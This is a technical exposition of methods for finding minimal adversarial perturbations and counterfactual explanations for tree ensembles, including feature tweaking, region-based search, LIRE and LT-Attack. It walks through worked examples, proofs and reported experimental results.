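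In a larger forest, the edits needed to follow one path may have to change many more votes. If 70 of 100 trees vote negative, at least 21 of them must switch for the majority to become positive. A path in a tree of depth 8 tests at most eight features, so its edits can switch that many votes only if those features also matter in many other trees. Feature tweaking is therefore more likely to work on inputs with a score close to zero, or on forests that rely heavily on a few features.

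However, it can make several changes together that are useless individually. In the three-feature example that misled coordinate descent, it flips b and c at once and finds the optimum.

Tolomei and colleagues limit the depth of each tree to the number of features n, which allows up to 2^n paths per tree, and give the worst-case complexity as O(2^n). The number of leaves is a more useful guide to the running time. For K trees with N leaves each and depth D, there are at most KN candidates, and testing each one takes about KD comparisons, so testing them all takes at most about K²ND comparisons.

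For a model with 1,000 trees of depth 4, that makes at most 16,000 candidates and 64 million comparisons. This is about as much work as one brute-force step of coordinate descent, but feature tweaking does it only once. The method is fast because it considers one path at a time instead of searching all leaf tuples, which is also why it misses the optimum in the example.

### Weighting and flipping binary features

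If all features are binary, the attacker only has to decide which ones to flip. Zhang and colleagues published a heuristic for this case in 2020. According to a paper by a different Zhang and colleagues, it assigns an empirical weight to each feature and is designed to keep the L0 distance small. It also requires each tree to vote either +1 or −1.

Binary votes make plateaus more common for coordinate descent, because a tree's vote can't change before the last flip needed to reach a new leaf. A weight can help choose between tied flips.

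A small forest shows how. It has five binary features, all 0 at the start, and three trees that vote −1 except in these cases:

- Tree P votes +1 if a and b are both 1.
- Tree Q votes +1 if a and c are both 1.
- Tree R votes +1 if d and e are both 1.

The attacker needs two positive votes. The smallest change that achieves this is flipping a, b and c, which makes P and Q vote positive, so r* is 3 under L0. No single flip changes any vote, so coordinate descent has no basis for choosing a over the others. Feature tweaking fails because each path makes only one tree's vote positive.

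One simple weighting rule uses only the trees that still vote negative. If a tree's positive leaf requires k flips, the tree adds 1/k to the weight of each of those k features. At the start, a receives 1/2 from P and 1/2 from Q, for a total of 1, while every other feature has a weight of 1/2. The attacker flips a and recalculates. P and Q now need one more flip each, so b and c have a weight of 1, and d and e stay at 1/2. Flipping b and then c changes the prediction after three flips in total, which is optimal.

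The same rule can also waste a flip. Suppose that a forest has five trees, two of which always vote positive, so the attacker needs only one more vote. The other three trees vote positive under these conditions:

- Tree P requires a, b and c to be 1.
- Tree Q requires a, d and e to be 1.
- Tree R requires f and g to be 1.

Flipping f and g is enough, but the rule flips a first because a receives 1/3 from each of P and Q, for a total of 2/3, while f and g have only 1/2 each. Every tree then still needs two more flips, so the attack uses three flips instead of two, a ratio of 1.5. Feature tweaking finds the optimum here because R's path contains exactly the two necessary changes.

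### Exact solutions for binary forests

The same group also formulated the exact problem as an integer linear programme, in which all variables are whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues report that solving it is about four times as fast as solving the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues.

Binary data simplifies the problem. The programme needs only one variable per feature, because each feature has only one possible test, and it needs no constraints to keep several thresholds on the same feature consistent. The distance is the number of flipped variables, and the attack succeeds if a majority of trees vote for the other class.

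The problem is still hard in the worst case, however. The 3-SAT proof of Kantchelian and colleagues uses leaves with value −m, but it also works with votes of +1 and −1. Each of the m clause trees votes −1 if its clause fails and +1 otherwise, and m − 1 additional trees always vote −1. If u clauses fail, the total is (m − u) − u − (m − 1) = 1 − 2u, which is positive only if every clause holds. A solver four times as fast can therefore still take exponential time on some forests.

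These simplifications do not carry over to ordinary boosted trees. Leaf values differ in size, so one strongly positive tree can outweigh several weakly negative ones, and replacing the values with votes could change the prediction. An attacker could treat each threshold test on a numeric feature as a binary feature, but some flips would then be impossible. In the example ensemble, "x1 above 7" cannot become true while "x1 above 4" is false. Moving x1 from 2 to just past 7 would also count as two flips, although it changes only one feature.

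### Attacking a substitute model

The weighting attack has a white-box version, in which the attacker reads the forest itself, and a version for attackers without access to the forest. These attackers train a substitute model, attack it, and hope the same changed inputs fool the real forest. Zhang and colleagues call this a special black-box setting.

A substitute model can imitate a decision tree poorly. Papernot and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate five kinds of digit classifier, starting from 100 images and using labels from the classifier under attack. After nine rounds of adding training inputs, the network trained with the basic procedure agreed with the decision tree on 62.75% of test images, compared with 78.01% to 82.17% for the other four kinds of classifier. Two refinements to the procedure did not improve agreement with the tree.

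Adversarial examples can still transfer between models that disagree this often. In a separate experiment by Papernot and colleagues, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples made for a logistic regression model. The changes used to make these examples averaged 11.5% in L1 size, about 11 times the average for the direct tree attack, so the result doesn't show that small changes transfer well.

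The number of flips needed to fool a substitute therefore gives an upper bound on the real forest's r* only if the forest also misclassifies the changed input. Running an exact solver on the substitute has the same limitation, because it finds the optimal perturbation for the substitute rather than the forest.

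## Searching only the regions that contain training data

Coordinate descent and feature tweaking start from the original input, and either can fail to find an adversarial example. An attacker who has some of the model's training data can avoid this by starting from points that the model assigns to the other class. The region-based attack of Yang and colleagues finds the boxes that contain such points and moves the input into the nearest box.

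### Dividing the input space into regions

Yang and colleagues wanted one attack that would work on many kinds of classifier, so that they could test defences such as their own adversarial pruning, which deletes training points close to the other class. They therefore use a general definition, in which a classifier is (s, m)-decomposable if the input space divides into s convex regions, each described by at most m linear constraints, and the prediction is constant within each region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

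A one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, has one region per training point. A decision tree with L leaves and depth D has L regions, and each needs at most D constraints because the path to a leaf contains at most D tests. For an ensemble of T such trees, each region is the box of a leaf tuple, so there are up to L^T regions with at most TD constraints each.

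### The exact version

For an input x, the exact attack finds the nearest point in every region with a different prediction and keeps the nearest of these points. Where P_i is a region and y_i its prediction, it computes

min over all i with y_i ≠ f(x) of ( min over z in P_i of ‖x − z‖ )

For a tree ensemble, this is the exhaustive search of boxes from the first section, so it finds the optimal perturbation.

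The inner minimum is easy to find, so the running time depends mainly on the number of regions. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 regions, but 100 such trees have up to 2^500 combinations of leaves.

Most of these combinations may be empty, as Yang and colleagues found for random forests trained on real data. In *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) show how to list only the non-empty ones. They add the trees one at a time, intersect every region found so far with every leaf of the new tree, and drop the empty intersections. On the example ensemble, this gives two regions after Tree 1, four after Tree 2 and eight after Tree 3.

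Dropping an empty combination early saves work because no later tree can make it non-empty. However, the number of regions never falls as trees are added, since the inputs in each region must reach at least one leaf of the next tree. In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's random forests, the count passed a million after a handful of trees, even though they chose small datasets for this test.

### The approximate version

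Yang and colleagues make the search manageable by considering only regions that contain training points close to the input. For an ordinary tree ensemble, the attack works as follows:

1. Take the s′ training points nearest to x whose labels differ from the prediction for x.
2. Pass each point through the ensemble and intersect the boxes of the leaves it reaches.
3. Clip x to each of the resulting boxes.
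4. Return the clipped point nearest to x.

None of these boxes can be empty, because each contains a training point. There are at most s′ of them, however many trees the ensemble has.

In step 3, Yang and colleagues solve a linear programme under L1 and L-infinity, or a quadratic programme under L2, instead of clipping. Their general method needs this because it also covers nearest-neighbour classifiers and trees that test combinations of features, whose regions have slanted sides. In a slanted region, the allowed values of x1 depend on x2, so the attack can't choose each feature separately. Clipping gives the exact nearest point in a box because the allowed values of each feature don't depend on the others.

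Clipping takes much less computation than solving the L-infinity programme. For 25 features and 100 trees of depth 5, the programme has 26 variables and up to 550 constraints, while clipping only compares each feature with the two ends of its interval.

On a handwritten-digit dataset, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's search took about 152 seconds per input for a forest with 50,711 slanted regions and 0.2 seconds for one with 55,000 boxes. Clipping may not account for the whole difference, because the two forests differ in other ways too.

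### A run on the example ensemble

Suppose the attacker has two positive training points, (5, 9) and (9, 1), and wants to change the prediction for (2, 2). The attack considers both points, with distances in L1:

| Training point | Distance to the point | Its box | Score | Clipped input, just past | Distance to the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | 8 | x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 6 | +2 | (7, 2) | 5 |
| (5, 9) | 10 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 6 | +4 | (4, 6) | 6 |

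The attack returns the point just past (7, 2), at a distance of 5, which is 1.67 times the optimal distance of 3. The optimal box, with x1 between 4 and 7 and x2 between 3 and 6, contains no training point, so the attack never searches it. With one more positive training point at (5, 5), the attack would have found the optimum.

A small s′ can also make the attack miss the nearest box, because the nearest training point may lie in a different one. Under L2, (9, 1) is closer to the input than (5, 9) (7.07 against 7.62), but its box is farther away (5 against 4.47). With s′ = 1, the attack would try only (9, 1) and return a point at distance 5. Clipping is fast enough that the attack can try every training point, which avoids this problem.

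Skipping boxes without data can still make the attack's result worse than the optimum, by a factor with no upper limit. For example, the input (3.9, 3.1) has a score of −2, and raising x1 by just over 0.1 makes the score positive. With the same two training points, the attack returns the point just past (4, 6), at an L1 distance of about 3, which is about 30 times the optimum. This ratio grows without limit as the input approaches the threshold at x1 = 4.

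Even with more training data, a search limited to regions that contain data can miss the closest adversarial example. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) shows that a classifier can lack robustness if it divides a line into cells and takes a majority vote of the training points in each. In the paper's example, all positive data lie between 0 and 0.25, and all negative data between 0.5 and 1. With enough data, the interval from 0.25 to 0.5 becomes a separate cell. It never receives any points, so the classifier labels it negative by default. An input at 0.2 has to move only 0.05 to reach this cell, but the nearest negative cell that contains data is 0.3 away, so the search would overestimate the minimum distance by a factor of six.

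The problem doesn't normally arise with a single decision tree, because training leaves at least one data point in every leaf, so an attack that tries every training point finds the optimum. In an ensemble, every leaf still contains training points, but there may be no point that reaches a given combination of leaves.

### Checking the prediction

Yang and colleagues argue that the approximate attack always returns a valid adversarial example, because each region it searches contains a training point whose label differs from the prediction for x. The argument holds for a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, where the region takes its label from that training point, but not for a forest, which may misclassify the point. The region then has the same prediction as x.

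For example, suppose the training data also include a positive point at (5, 2), which the example ensemble misclassifies with a score of −1. Clipping the input (2, 2) to that point's box gives the point just past (4, 2), at an L1 distance of 2. The attack would choose this point over the one at distance 5, although the ensemble still classifies it as negative. If the training data included a positive point at (3, 1), which lies in the same box as the input, clipping would change nothing and the attack would return the original input at a distance of 0.

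Invalid candidates like these can easily be the closest ones found, because the boxes nearest an input often share its prediction, so the attack must check each candidate's prediction before comparing distances. The check takes almost no extra computation, since the leaves that the training point reaches already give the score of its box.

Misclassified training points are probably common in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Their trees had a maximum depth of 5, and their forests had a test accuracy of only about 75% on two of the nine datasets, covtype and diabetes.

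Selecting points by label also excludes some useful ones. For example, a negative training point at (6, 5) would lie in the optimal box, where the ensemble predicts positive. The attack would skip it because of its label, even though clipping to its box gives the optimum.

Using the model's predictions instead of the labels in step 1 solves both problems. *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* (2020), a UCSD ML blog post about the same work, describes a search closer to this version. It covers regions that contain at least one training example and whose prediction differs from the input's. An attacker who selects points this way needs no labels and could use any similar inputs in place of the training data.

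### Results on random forests

Yang and colleagues tested the approximate attack on random forests, using the same nine datasets and L-infinity measure as in their tests on single decision trees. They again attacked 100 correctly classified inputs per dataset and searched up to s′ = 100 regions for each. They reduced the images to 25 features with principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the pixels with combinations of them that capture most of the variation. The paper doesn't give the number of trees, but an example run from their published code uses 100.

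They compared the results with the black-box attack from those earlier tests, a hard-label attack that sees only the predicted class. The table gives the average size of the changes:

| Dataset | Features | Training points | Hard-label attack | Region-based attack | Region-based ÷ hard-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 14 | 490 | 0.364 | 0.446 | 1.23 |
| cancer | 10 | 483 | 0.451 | 0.383 | 0.85 |
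| covtype | 54 | 2,000 | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.92 |
| diabetes | 8 | 568 | 0.181 | 0.184 | 1.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 vs 6 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.206 | 0.188 | 0.91 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 vs 5 | 25 | 12,000 | 0.188 | 0.246 | 1.31 |
| fourclass | 2 | 662 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.84 |
| halfmoon | 2 | 2,000 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.82 |
| MNIST, 1 vs 7 | 25 | 13,007 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

The region-based attack makes smaller changes on five datasets. Yang and colleagues count the other four as wins for the hard-label attack, but one of these is a tie to three decimal places. This is a modest result for an attack that can read the whole model and its training data. (On large boosted models, Zhang and colleagues found it much weaker.)

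The table doesn't show how close either attack comes to the optimum. Yang and colleagues considered both the exact region-based attack and the MILP infeasible for these forests, but the optimum could probably have been computed for fourclass and halfmoon. If the forests had 100 trees of depth 5, they contained at most 3,100 thresholds. With two features, these thresholds divide the plane into at most about 2.4 million cells, few enough to check one by one.

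On single trees, the hard-label attack's average change was 1.31 to 1.99 times the optimum. If it is roughly as far from the optimum on forests, the region-based attack is still well above the optimum even on the five datasets where it does better, because it improves on the hard-label attack by only 8% to 18%.

Most of the loss probably comes from regions without data. Yang and colleagues also ran the exact and approximate attacks on one-nearest-neighbour classifiers, where every region contains a training point. The two attacks' average changes differed by at most 0.003 on all nine datasets, so limiting the search to nearby points had little effect.

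### The same search for counterfactual explanations

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use a similar search, called live region search (LIRE), to find counterfactual explanations. A region is "live" if it contains at least one point from the training, validation or test data. LIRE takes each region's prediction from the forest, so every result has the desired prediction.

LIRE does most of its work in advance. It passes every data point through the forest once, stores the lower and upper ends of each live box, and groups the boxes by predicted class. For a new input x, it computes the distance to every box of the desired class and clips x to the nearest one. With a_j and b_j as the ends of a box on feature j, the L1 distance is

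Σ_j [ max(a_j − x_j, 0) + max(x_j − b_j, 0) ]

This calculation no longer uses the trees, so its cost depends only on the number of boxes and features. There can't be more live boxes than data points, although ordinary forests approach this limit after a few trees. The forests in the following table have 100 fully grown trees, except in the last row:

| Dataset | Features | Live regions | Seconds per input |
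|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 9 | 337 | 0.0002 |
| spambase | 57 | 3,211 | 0.006 |
| letter | 16 | 14,532 | 0.0009 |
| MNIST | 784 | 55,000 | 0.2 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 | 103,692 | 0.2 |
| Swarm | 2,400 | 8,607 | 0.8 |
| Swarm, 1,000 trees | 2,400 | 12,901 | 1.3 |

On Swarm, ten times as many trees increased the time by only about 60%, roughly in line with the increase in live regions. The longer time is slightly above the one-second limit that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada claim for their largest experiments.

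Clipping also produces much smaller changes than moving to the nearest data point with the desired prediction. On MNIST, that simpler method's changes were 1.41 times as large as LIRE's under L2 and 1.88 times under L1. On Swarm with 1,000 trees, the factors were 5.31 and 18.59. The simpler method can never find a smaller change than LIRE, because each data point lies inside one of the boxes that LIRE searches.

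LIRE does less well when compared with the optimum. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada ran OCEAN, an exact solver also based on mixed-integer programming, on ten inputs per dataset with a limit of 500 seconds each. Under L2, it finished on three datasets, all with forests of 100 trees. LIRE's average change was about 2.1 times the optimum on breast cancer and on a climate dataset, and about 11 times on spambase. These ratios are rough because ten inputs are few and the distances varied widely between them.

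Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada call the approximation "quite good" based on a different comparison, against exhaustive search on forests small enough to search completely. Even on these forests, the approximation became worse as they added trees. The number of non-empty regions kept growing exponentially, while the number of live regions could not exceed the number of data points.

The same experiments included feature tweaking, which doesn't need data points. It found a valid change for every input on four datasets, for 67% of inputs on a yeast dataset, and for none on MNIST. It ran out of time on the larger datasets. On spambase, it took about 90 seconds per input, but its average change was only 0.54 times as large as LIRE's under L2 and 0.37 times as large under L1. Following individual tree paths can therefore reach close regions that contain no data.

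For an explanation, staying near the training data can be worth a larger change to the input. In one of Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's examples, LIRE changes an image of a 1 into a 4 by adding a horizontal stroke. Another solution, outside the live regions, is closer to the original but looks less realistic. An attacker would prefer the closer solution, both because the change is smaller and because the image with the added stroke may not reveal an error. If that image really looks like a 4, the forest is right to classify it as one.

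## Leaf-tuple search: changing one tree's leaf at a time

On the example ensemble, the region-based attack stopped just past (7, 2) and missed the optimum just past (4, 3). The leaf tuples of these two points differ only in Tree 3, which gives +2 at the first point and +1 at the second. An attack that could change just that leaf would move from the first point to the optimum in one step.

LT-Attack, short for leaf tuple attack, makes swaps of this kind. Zhang and colleagues published it in 2020 in their paper on the 400-tree digit model. The attack starts from a point that the model misclassifies and works back towards the original input:

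1. List the valid leaf tuples that differ from the current one in exactly one tree.
2. Discard those that give the original prediction.
3. Find the remaining tuple whose box is nearest to the original input. If it is nearer than the current box, move there and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

LT-Attack starts with an adversarial example and only has to shrink the change, whereas coordinate descent starts from the original input and may never reach an adversarial example. Each LT-Attack move reduces the distance to the original input, so the search never returns to an earlier leaf tuple, and it must end because the number of tuples is finite.

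The attack finds a starting point without training data by adding Gaussian noise to the input until the prediction flips. It then uses binary search along the line back to the input to find a closer point that the model still misclassifies. Zhang and colleagues repeat this 20 times and keep the best final result.

Even after the binary search, the starting leaf tuple can be far from the optimal one. On the digit model, the two differed in a median of 115 of the 400 trees. Searching every tuple within that distance is impossible, so the attack has to cover it in small moves.

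### Three kinds of neighbour

The tuples that the attack considers in one iteration are its neighbourhood. A larger neighbourhood makes the attack less likely to stop early, but takes longer to search. A reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues considered this trade-off between speed and optimality the most important choice in the method. The paper compares three options.

The smallest neighbourhood changes one feature at a time. The attack starts from the point in the current box nearest to the original input and moves one feature just across one side of the box. With d features there are at most 2d such moves, and if no two trees share a threshold, each move changes the leaf of only one tree. This search is weak because a leaf in a tree of depth 8 can depend on eight features, and reaching it may require changing several of them together. On Zhang and colleagues' two-feature example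 ensemble, the search cannot leave its starting box.

A much more thorough option is to try every leaf of every tree. For each leaf, the attack moves the current point into the leaf's box. This may also change which leaves the point reaches in other trees, so the attack has to run the whole ensemble on the new point. With K trees of depth l, there are up to K · 2^l leaves to try, and each prediction takes up to K · l comparisons. An iteration on 400 trees of depth 8 could take about 328 million comparisons.

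LT-Attack considers the valid tuples at Hamming distance 1 from the current one. If all thresholds are distinct, these include every single-feature move, as well as moves that change several features but only one tree. They exclude any tuple whose new leaf has a box that conflicts with the current leaf of another tree. The other leaves stay the same, so the attack can compute the new score without running the ensemble.

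Zhang and colleagues tested boosted trees with ordinary training and measured the average L2 size of the changes over 500 test inputs per dataset. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset with 28 features.

| Dataset | One feature at a time | Every leaf | Hamming distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | .229 in .069 s | .081 in 2.37 s | .108 in .105 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | .181 in .061 s | .080 in 3.93 s | .096 in .224 s |
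| HIGGS | .011 in .023 s | .008 in 3.17 s | .009 in .031 s |

On MNIST, LT-Attack takes about 1.5 times as long as the single-feature search but finds changes less than half as large. Trying every leaf makes the changes another 25% smaller but takes about 23 times as long as LT-Attack. Their average size is still nearly twice the optimal average of 0.043.

LT-Attack has less of an advantage over single-feature moves on HIGGS, where its changes are about 18% smaller than theirs. Trying every leaf on HIGGS takes about 102 times as long and reduces the average change only from .009 to .008.

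For these experiments, Zhang and colleagues switched off the random noise that LT-Attack normally uses to escape dead ends, so the table compares the neighbourhoods alone.

### One iteration step by step

Suppose the attack has a current leaf tuple whose score has the desired sign. An iteration works as follows:

1. Clip the original input to the current box.
2. Find the bounding trees, which are the trees whose leaf boxes have a side that passes through the clipped point.
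3. For each bounding tree, set its box aside and intersect the boxes of all the other trees.
4. Go down the bounding tree from its root and collect every other leaf whose box meets this intersection.
5. Compute the score and distance for each leaf collected.
6. Move to the nearest tuple with the desired prediction if it is nearer than the current one.

In step 4, the attack can check each new leaf against a single box, the intersection of the other trees' current leaves, instead of testing it against every other tree. The new leaf forms a valid tuple exactly when it overlaps that box. LT-Attack takes this use of boxes from the verifier of Chen and colleagues.

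The attack keeps two sorted lists for each feature, one with the lower ends of the trees' boxes and one with the upper ends. The current interval runs from the highest lower end to the lowest upper end. If the attack removes the box that sets one of these bounds, the next value in that list shows how far the feature can move before it leaves another tree's box.

Step 5 uses only the leaf that changes. The new score is the old score minus the old leaf value plus the new one. The distance can change only on features that the old or new leaf restricts, and a path of depth l restricts at most l features.

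LT-Attack uses only the leaves' boxes and values, so reordering the tests inside a tree doesn't affect it as long as the leaves stay the same.

### Why only bounding trees can help

In many models, Step 2 lets the attack ignore most of the trees. Zhang and colleagues prove that this never excludes a useful move, because any tuple at Hamming distance 1 that is nearer to the original input than the current tuple must differ from it in the leaf of a bounding tree.

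For the proof, let x be the original input, p the nearest point to x in the current box, and q the nearest point to x in the neighbouring tuple's box. We assume q is nearer to x than p is.

- There must be at least one feature on which q is closer to x than p is. If q were at least as far away on every feature, its total distance could not be smaller.
- On that feature, x lies outside the current box's interval. Otherwise clipping would have left the feature unchanged, and q could not be any closer.
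- Suppose x lies below the interval. Then p is at the interval's lower end, and q must be beyond that end, outside the current box. If x lies above the interval, the same argument applies to the upper end.
- The current box is the intersection of the leaf boxes of all the trees, so at least one tree's leaf box has this same end. That tree is a bounding tree by definition.
- Since q lies outside this tree's current leaf box, the tree must have a different leaf in the neighbouring tuple. But only one tree differs between the two tuples, so this is the tree that changes.

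The theorem does not guarantee that every bounding tree offers a useful move. A bounding tree's other leaves may be farther from the input or restore the original prediction, so the attack still checks distances and scores.

Zhang and colleagues state the result for L1, L2 and L-infinity and note that the attack can also use other distance measures. The proof requires only that the distance can't fall unless at least one feature moves closer to its original value. It therefore also covers L0, and a weighted L1 distance for an attacker who finds some features harder to change than others.

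The argument also shows why the search takes much more computation as the neighbourhood grows. A nearer tuple at any Hamming distance must change at least one bounding tree, but at distance 2 the other tree can be any tree in the ensemble. The digit model has about 125 bounding trees per iteration on average. The attack searches these one at a time at distance 1, but at distance 2 it would have to consider about 42,000 pairs of trees, each with several combinations of leaves.

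### A run on the example ensemble

Suppose the original input is (2, 2), as before, and the attack starts from (8, 7) under L1. We skip the binary search, which would lead straight into the optimal box here.

At (8, 7), the trees give +1, +2 and +2, for a score of +5. The box contains all inputs with x1 above 7, as Tree 3 requires, and x2 above 6, as Tree 2 requires. Clipping moves the point to just past (7, 6), which reduces the distance from 11 to 9. Trees 2 and 3 are the bounding trees. The attack skips Tree 1 because it requires only that x1 be above 4.

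The full run takes two moves and a final check:

| Iteration | Tree changed | New leaf | New box | Score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 6 | +2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 > 6 | +4 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 ≤ 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7, 3 < x2 ≤ 6 | +1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | x1 ≤ 4, 3 < x2 ≤ 6 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 4 < x1 ≤ 7, x2 ≤ 3 | −1 | 2 |
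| 3 | 3 | +2 | x1 > 7, x2 ≤ 6 | +2 | 5 |

In the first iteration, both neighbours have a positive score, so the attack moves to the nearer one, just past (7, 2). Tree 3's −1 leaf is not among the neighbours because it requires x2 to be at most 3, which conflicts with Tree 2's current leaf.

In the second iteration, x2 is back at its original value, and Tree 3 is the only bounding tree. The other two trees require only that x1 be above 4 and x2 be at most 6, and all of Tree 3's leaves overlap this region. The −1 leaf would give a distance of 2 but would restore the negative prediction, so the attack takes the +1 leaf, which makes the score 2 − 2 + 1 = +1. The change to x1 falls from 5 to 2 and the change to x2 rises from 0 to 1, for a total distance of 3.

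In the third iteration, the two nearer neighbours have negative scores and the only one with a positive score is farther away. The attack stops just past (4, 3), which is the optimum.

The second move both lowers x1 and raises x2, which a single-feature move can't do. From just past (7, 2), lowering x1 to 7 gives a score of −1, and raising x2 past 6 only increases the distance, so the single-feature search stops at a distance of 5. A path through positive points exists, but it has to raise x2 past 3, increasing the distance from 5 to 6, before lowering x1 towards 4. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example to explain why hard-label attacks, which follow the border between the classes in small steps, get stuck on tree ensembles.

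Trying every leaf also misses the optimum here. In the first iteration, moving into Tree 1's −2 leaf takes x1 below 7, so Tree 3 changes as well. This gives the point just past (2, 6), with score +1 and distance 4. The point is nearer than the best neighbour at Hamming distance 1, so the search moves there, but it then finds no nearer positive point by changing another leaf and stops with a ratio of 1.33. A larger neighbourhood gives better results on average, as the measurements above show, but a greedy search can still make a good first move and then be unable to improve on it.

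The attack also finds the optimum under the other two norms it supports, but by a different route. Under L2, it first moves to just past (4, 6), at a distance of 4.47, instead of just past (7, 2), at a distance of 5. Changing Tree 2's leaf then leads to the optimal box, at a distance of 2.24. Under L-infinity, the distances along the same route are 5, 4 and 2.

### What an iteration costs

For K trees of depth l and d features, Zhang and colleagues give the following costs, leaving out constant factors:

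| Operation | Cost | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Build the sorted lists | K l log K | once per run |
| Find the bounding trees | d log K | every iteration |
| Set a tree's box aside | l log K | every bounding tree |
| Collect the leaves that meet the remaining box | at most 2^l | every bounding tree |
| Compute a new score | constant | every neighbour |
| Compute a new distance | l | every neighbour with the desired prediction |
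| Update the lists after a move | l log K | every move |

The running time therefore depends mainly on the number of bounding trees and the number of leaves that each one offers.

If no two trees share a threshold, there are at most d bounding trees, because at most one side of the box stops each feature from returning to its original value. Features that have already returned add no bounding trees. Zhang and colleagues expect many unimportant features to return easily, which would keep the number well below d.

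The number of leaves depends on how much room the other trees leave. Let k be the number of the bounding tree's thresholds that pass through the intersection of the other trees' boxes. The tree then offers at most

2^min(k, l) − 1

neighbours. A tree of depth l has at most 2^l leaves, and one of these is the current leaf. Also, k thresholds can cut a box into at most 2^k pieces, and each leaf that meets the box contains at least one of them.

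In the example's first iteration, the other trees restrict Tree 3 to x1 above 4 and x2 above 6. Only its threshold at x1 = 7 crosses this region, so k is 1 and the tree has one neighbour. In the second iteration, the region is x1 above 4 and x2 at most 6. Both of Tree 3's thresholds cross it, so k is 2 and the bound is 3, but the tree has only two neighbours because it has three leaves.

In a large ensemble, the intersection of several hundred boxes is usually small, and few of a tree's thresholds pass through it. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 5.0 neighbours per tree on MNIST, where a tree of depth 8 could have up to 255.

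They also report these averages over 500 test inputs per dataset (fewer for the smallest two), for boosted models with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Bounding trees | Neighbours per iteration | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 8 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
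| webspam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 37.0 | 129.7 | 100.7 |
| covtype | 54 | 160 | 8 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 107.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 124.7 | 367.9 | 159.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 149.1 | 717.4 | 236.8 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 374.2 | 256.5 | 121.7 |

The number of features affects the size of the neighbourhood more than the number of trees does. The HIGGS model has 300 trees but only 28 features, and the search considers 24 neighbours per iteration. The webspam model has a third as many trees but about nine times as many features, and its neighbourhood is more than five times as large.

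The last row has fewer neighbours than bounding trees, which looks odd because each bounding tree would produce at least one neighbour if all thresholds were distinct. Shared thresholds and early termination, which the next part covers, could both explain the lower number.

On MNIST, a run takes about 159 iterations and considers about 368 neighbours in each, or roughly 59,000 in total. Updating the distance takes up to eight operations per neighbour, so an iteration needs at most about 2,900 such operations. Passing one input through 400 trees of depth 8 takes up to 3,200 comparisons. These counts leave out the work of finding the neighbours, but they agree with Zhang and colleagues' estimate that an iteration takes about as much computation as one prediction.

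Black-box attacks need many predictions per iteration. Zhang and colleagues count 200 for SignOPT and between 100 and 632 for HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), two hard-label attacks that use the predictions to estimate a good direction. They count 100 for Cube, a random search. *Symmetry Defense Against XGBoost Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2023) describes how Cube changes a random subset of features at each iteration and keeps the change if it moves the model closer to an error. By Zhang and colleagues' counts, a whole LT-Attack run on MNIST from one starting point needs fewer predictions than one iteration of SignOPT.

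### Shared thresholds

So far, we have assumed that no two trees use the same threshold on the same feature. This assumption often fails in practice. A pixel in a digit image has 256 possible values, so it has only 255 useful thresholds, and hundreds of trees may test the same informative pixels.

If two trees share a threshold on the same feature, crossing it changes both leaves at once. Changing either tree's leaf alone would require the feature to be on both sides of the threshold, so no tuple at Hamming distance 1 lies on the other side.

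For example, we can add a fourth tree to the example ensemble that gives −0.5 if x2 is at most 6, and +0.5 otherwise. The optimal box still has a positive score (+0.5), so r* remains 3 under L1. From (8, 7), however, the attack can no longer change Tree 2 by itself, because Tree 4 requires x2 to be above 6. It can change only Tree 3, which takes it to just past (4, 6), and then Tree 1, which takes it to just past (2, 6). There it gets stuck at a distance of 4.

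Zhang and colleagues solve this by letting an iteration change the leaves of several trees if crossing the same threshold causes all the changes. In the example, the attack can now bring x2 below 6 by changing the leaves of Trees 2 and 4 together. It moves to just past (7, 2), where the score is +1.5, and then to the optimum as before.

### Ties and early termination

Several neighbours can be equally near under L1 or L-infinity. Ties are especially common under L-infinity because it measures only the largest change, so changing another feature often leaves the distance the same. LT-Attack breaks ties by choosing the neighbour with the smallest L2 distance. For example, the points just past (2, 6) and (4, 6) are both at an L-infinity distance of 4 from (2, 2), but their L2 distances are 4 and 4.47, so the attack would prefer the first.

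This rule favours moves that bring the other features closer to their original values, but it can't guarantee a better final result. In the example ensemble, no single leaf change from just past (2, 6) leads to a nearer positive box, but one from just past (4, 6) leads to the optimum. These two points are not candidates in the same iteration of the run above, so the attack never chooses between them.

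In the published pseudocode, the L2 comparison only chooses between neighbours, and the attack still stops unless the distance in the main norm falls. If two features share the largest change under L-infinity, moving just one of them closer to its original value is therefore not enough to keep the attack going.

Finding the best neighbour in every iteration can also be wasteful, since many moves reduce the distance early in a run. The attack therefore sorts the features by the size of their change, largest first. If changing a tree that bounds the first feature gives a nearer adversarial example, the attack accepts it without searching the rest.

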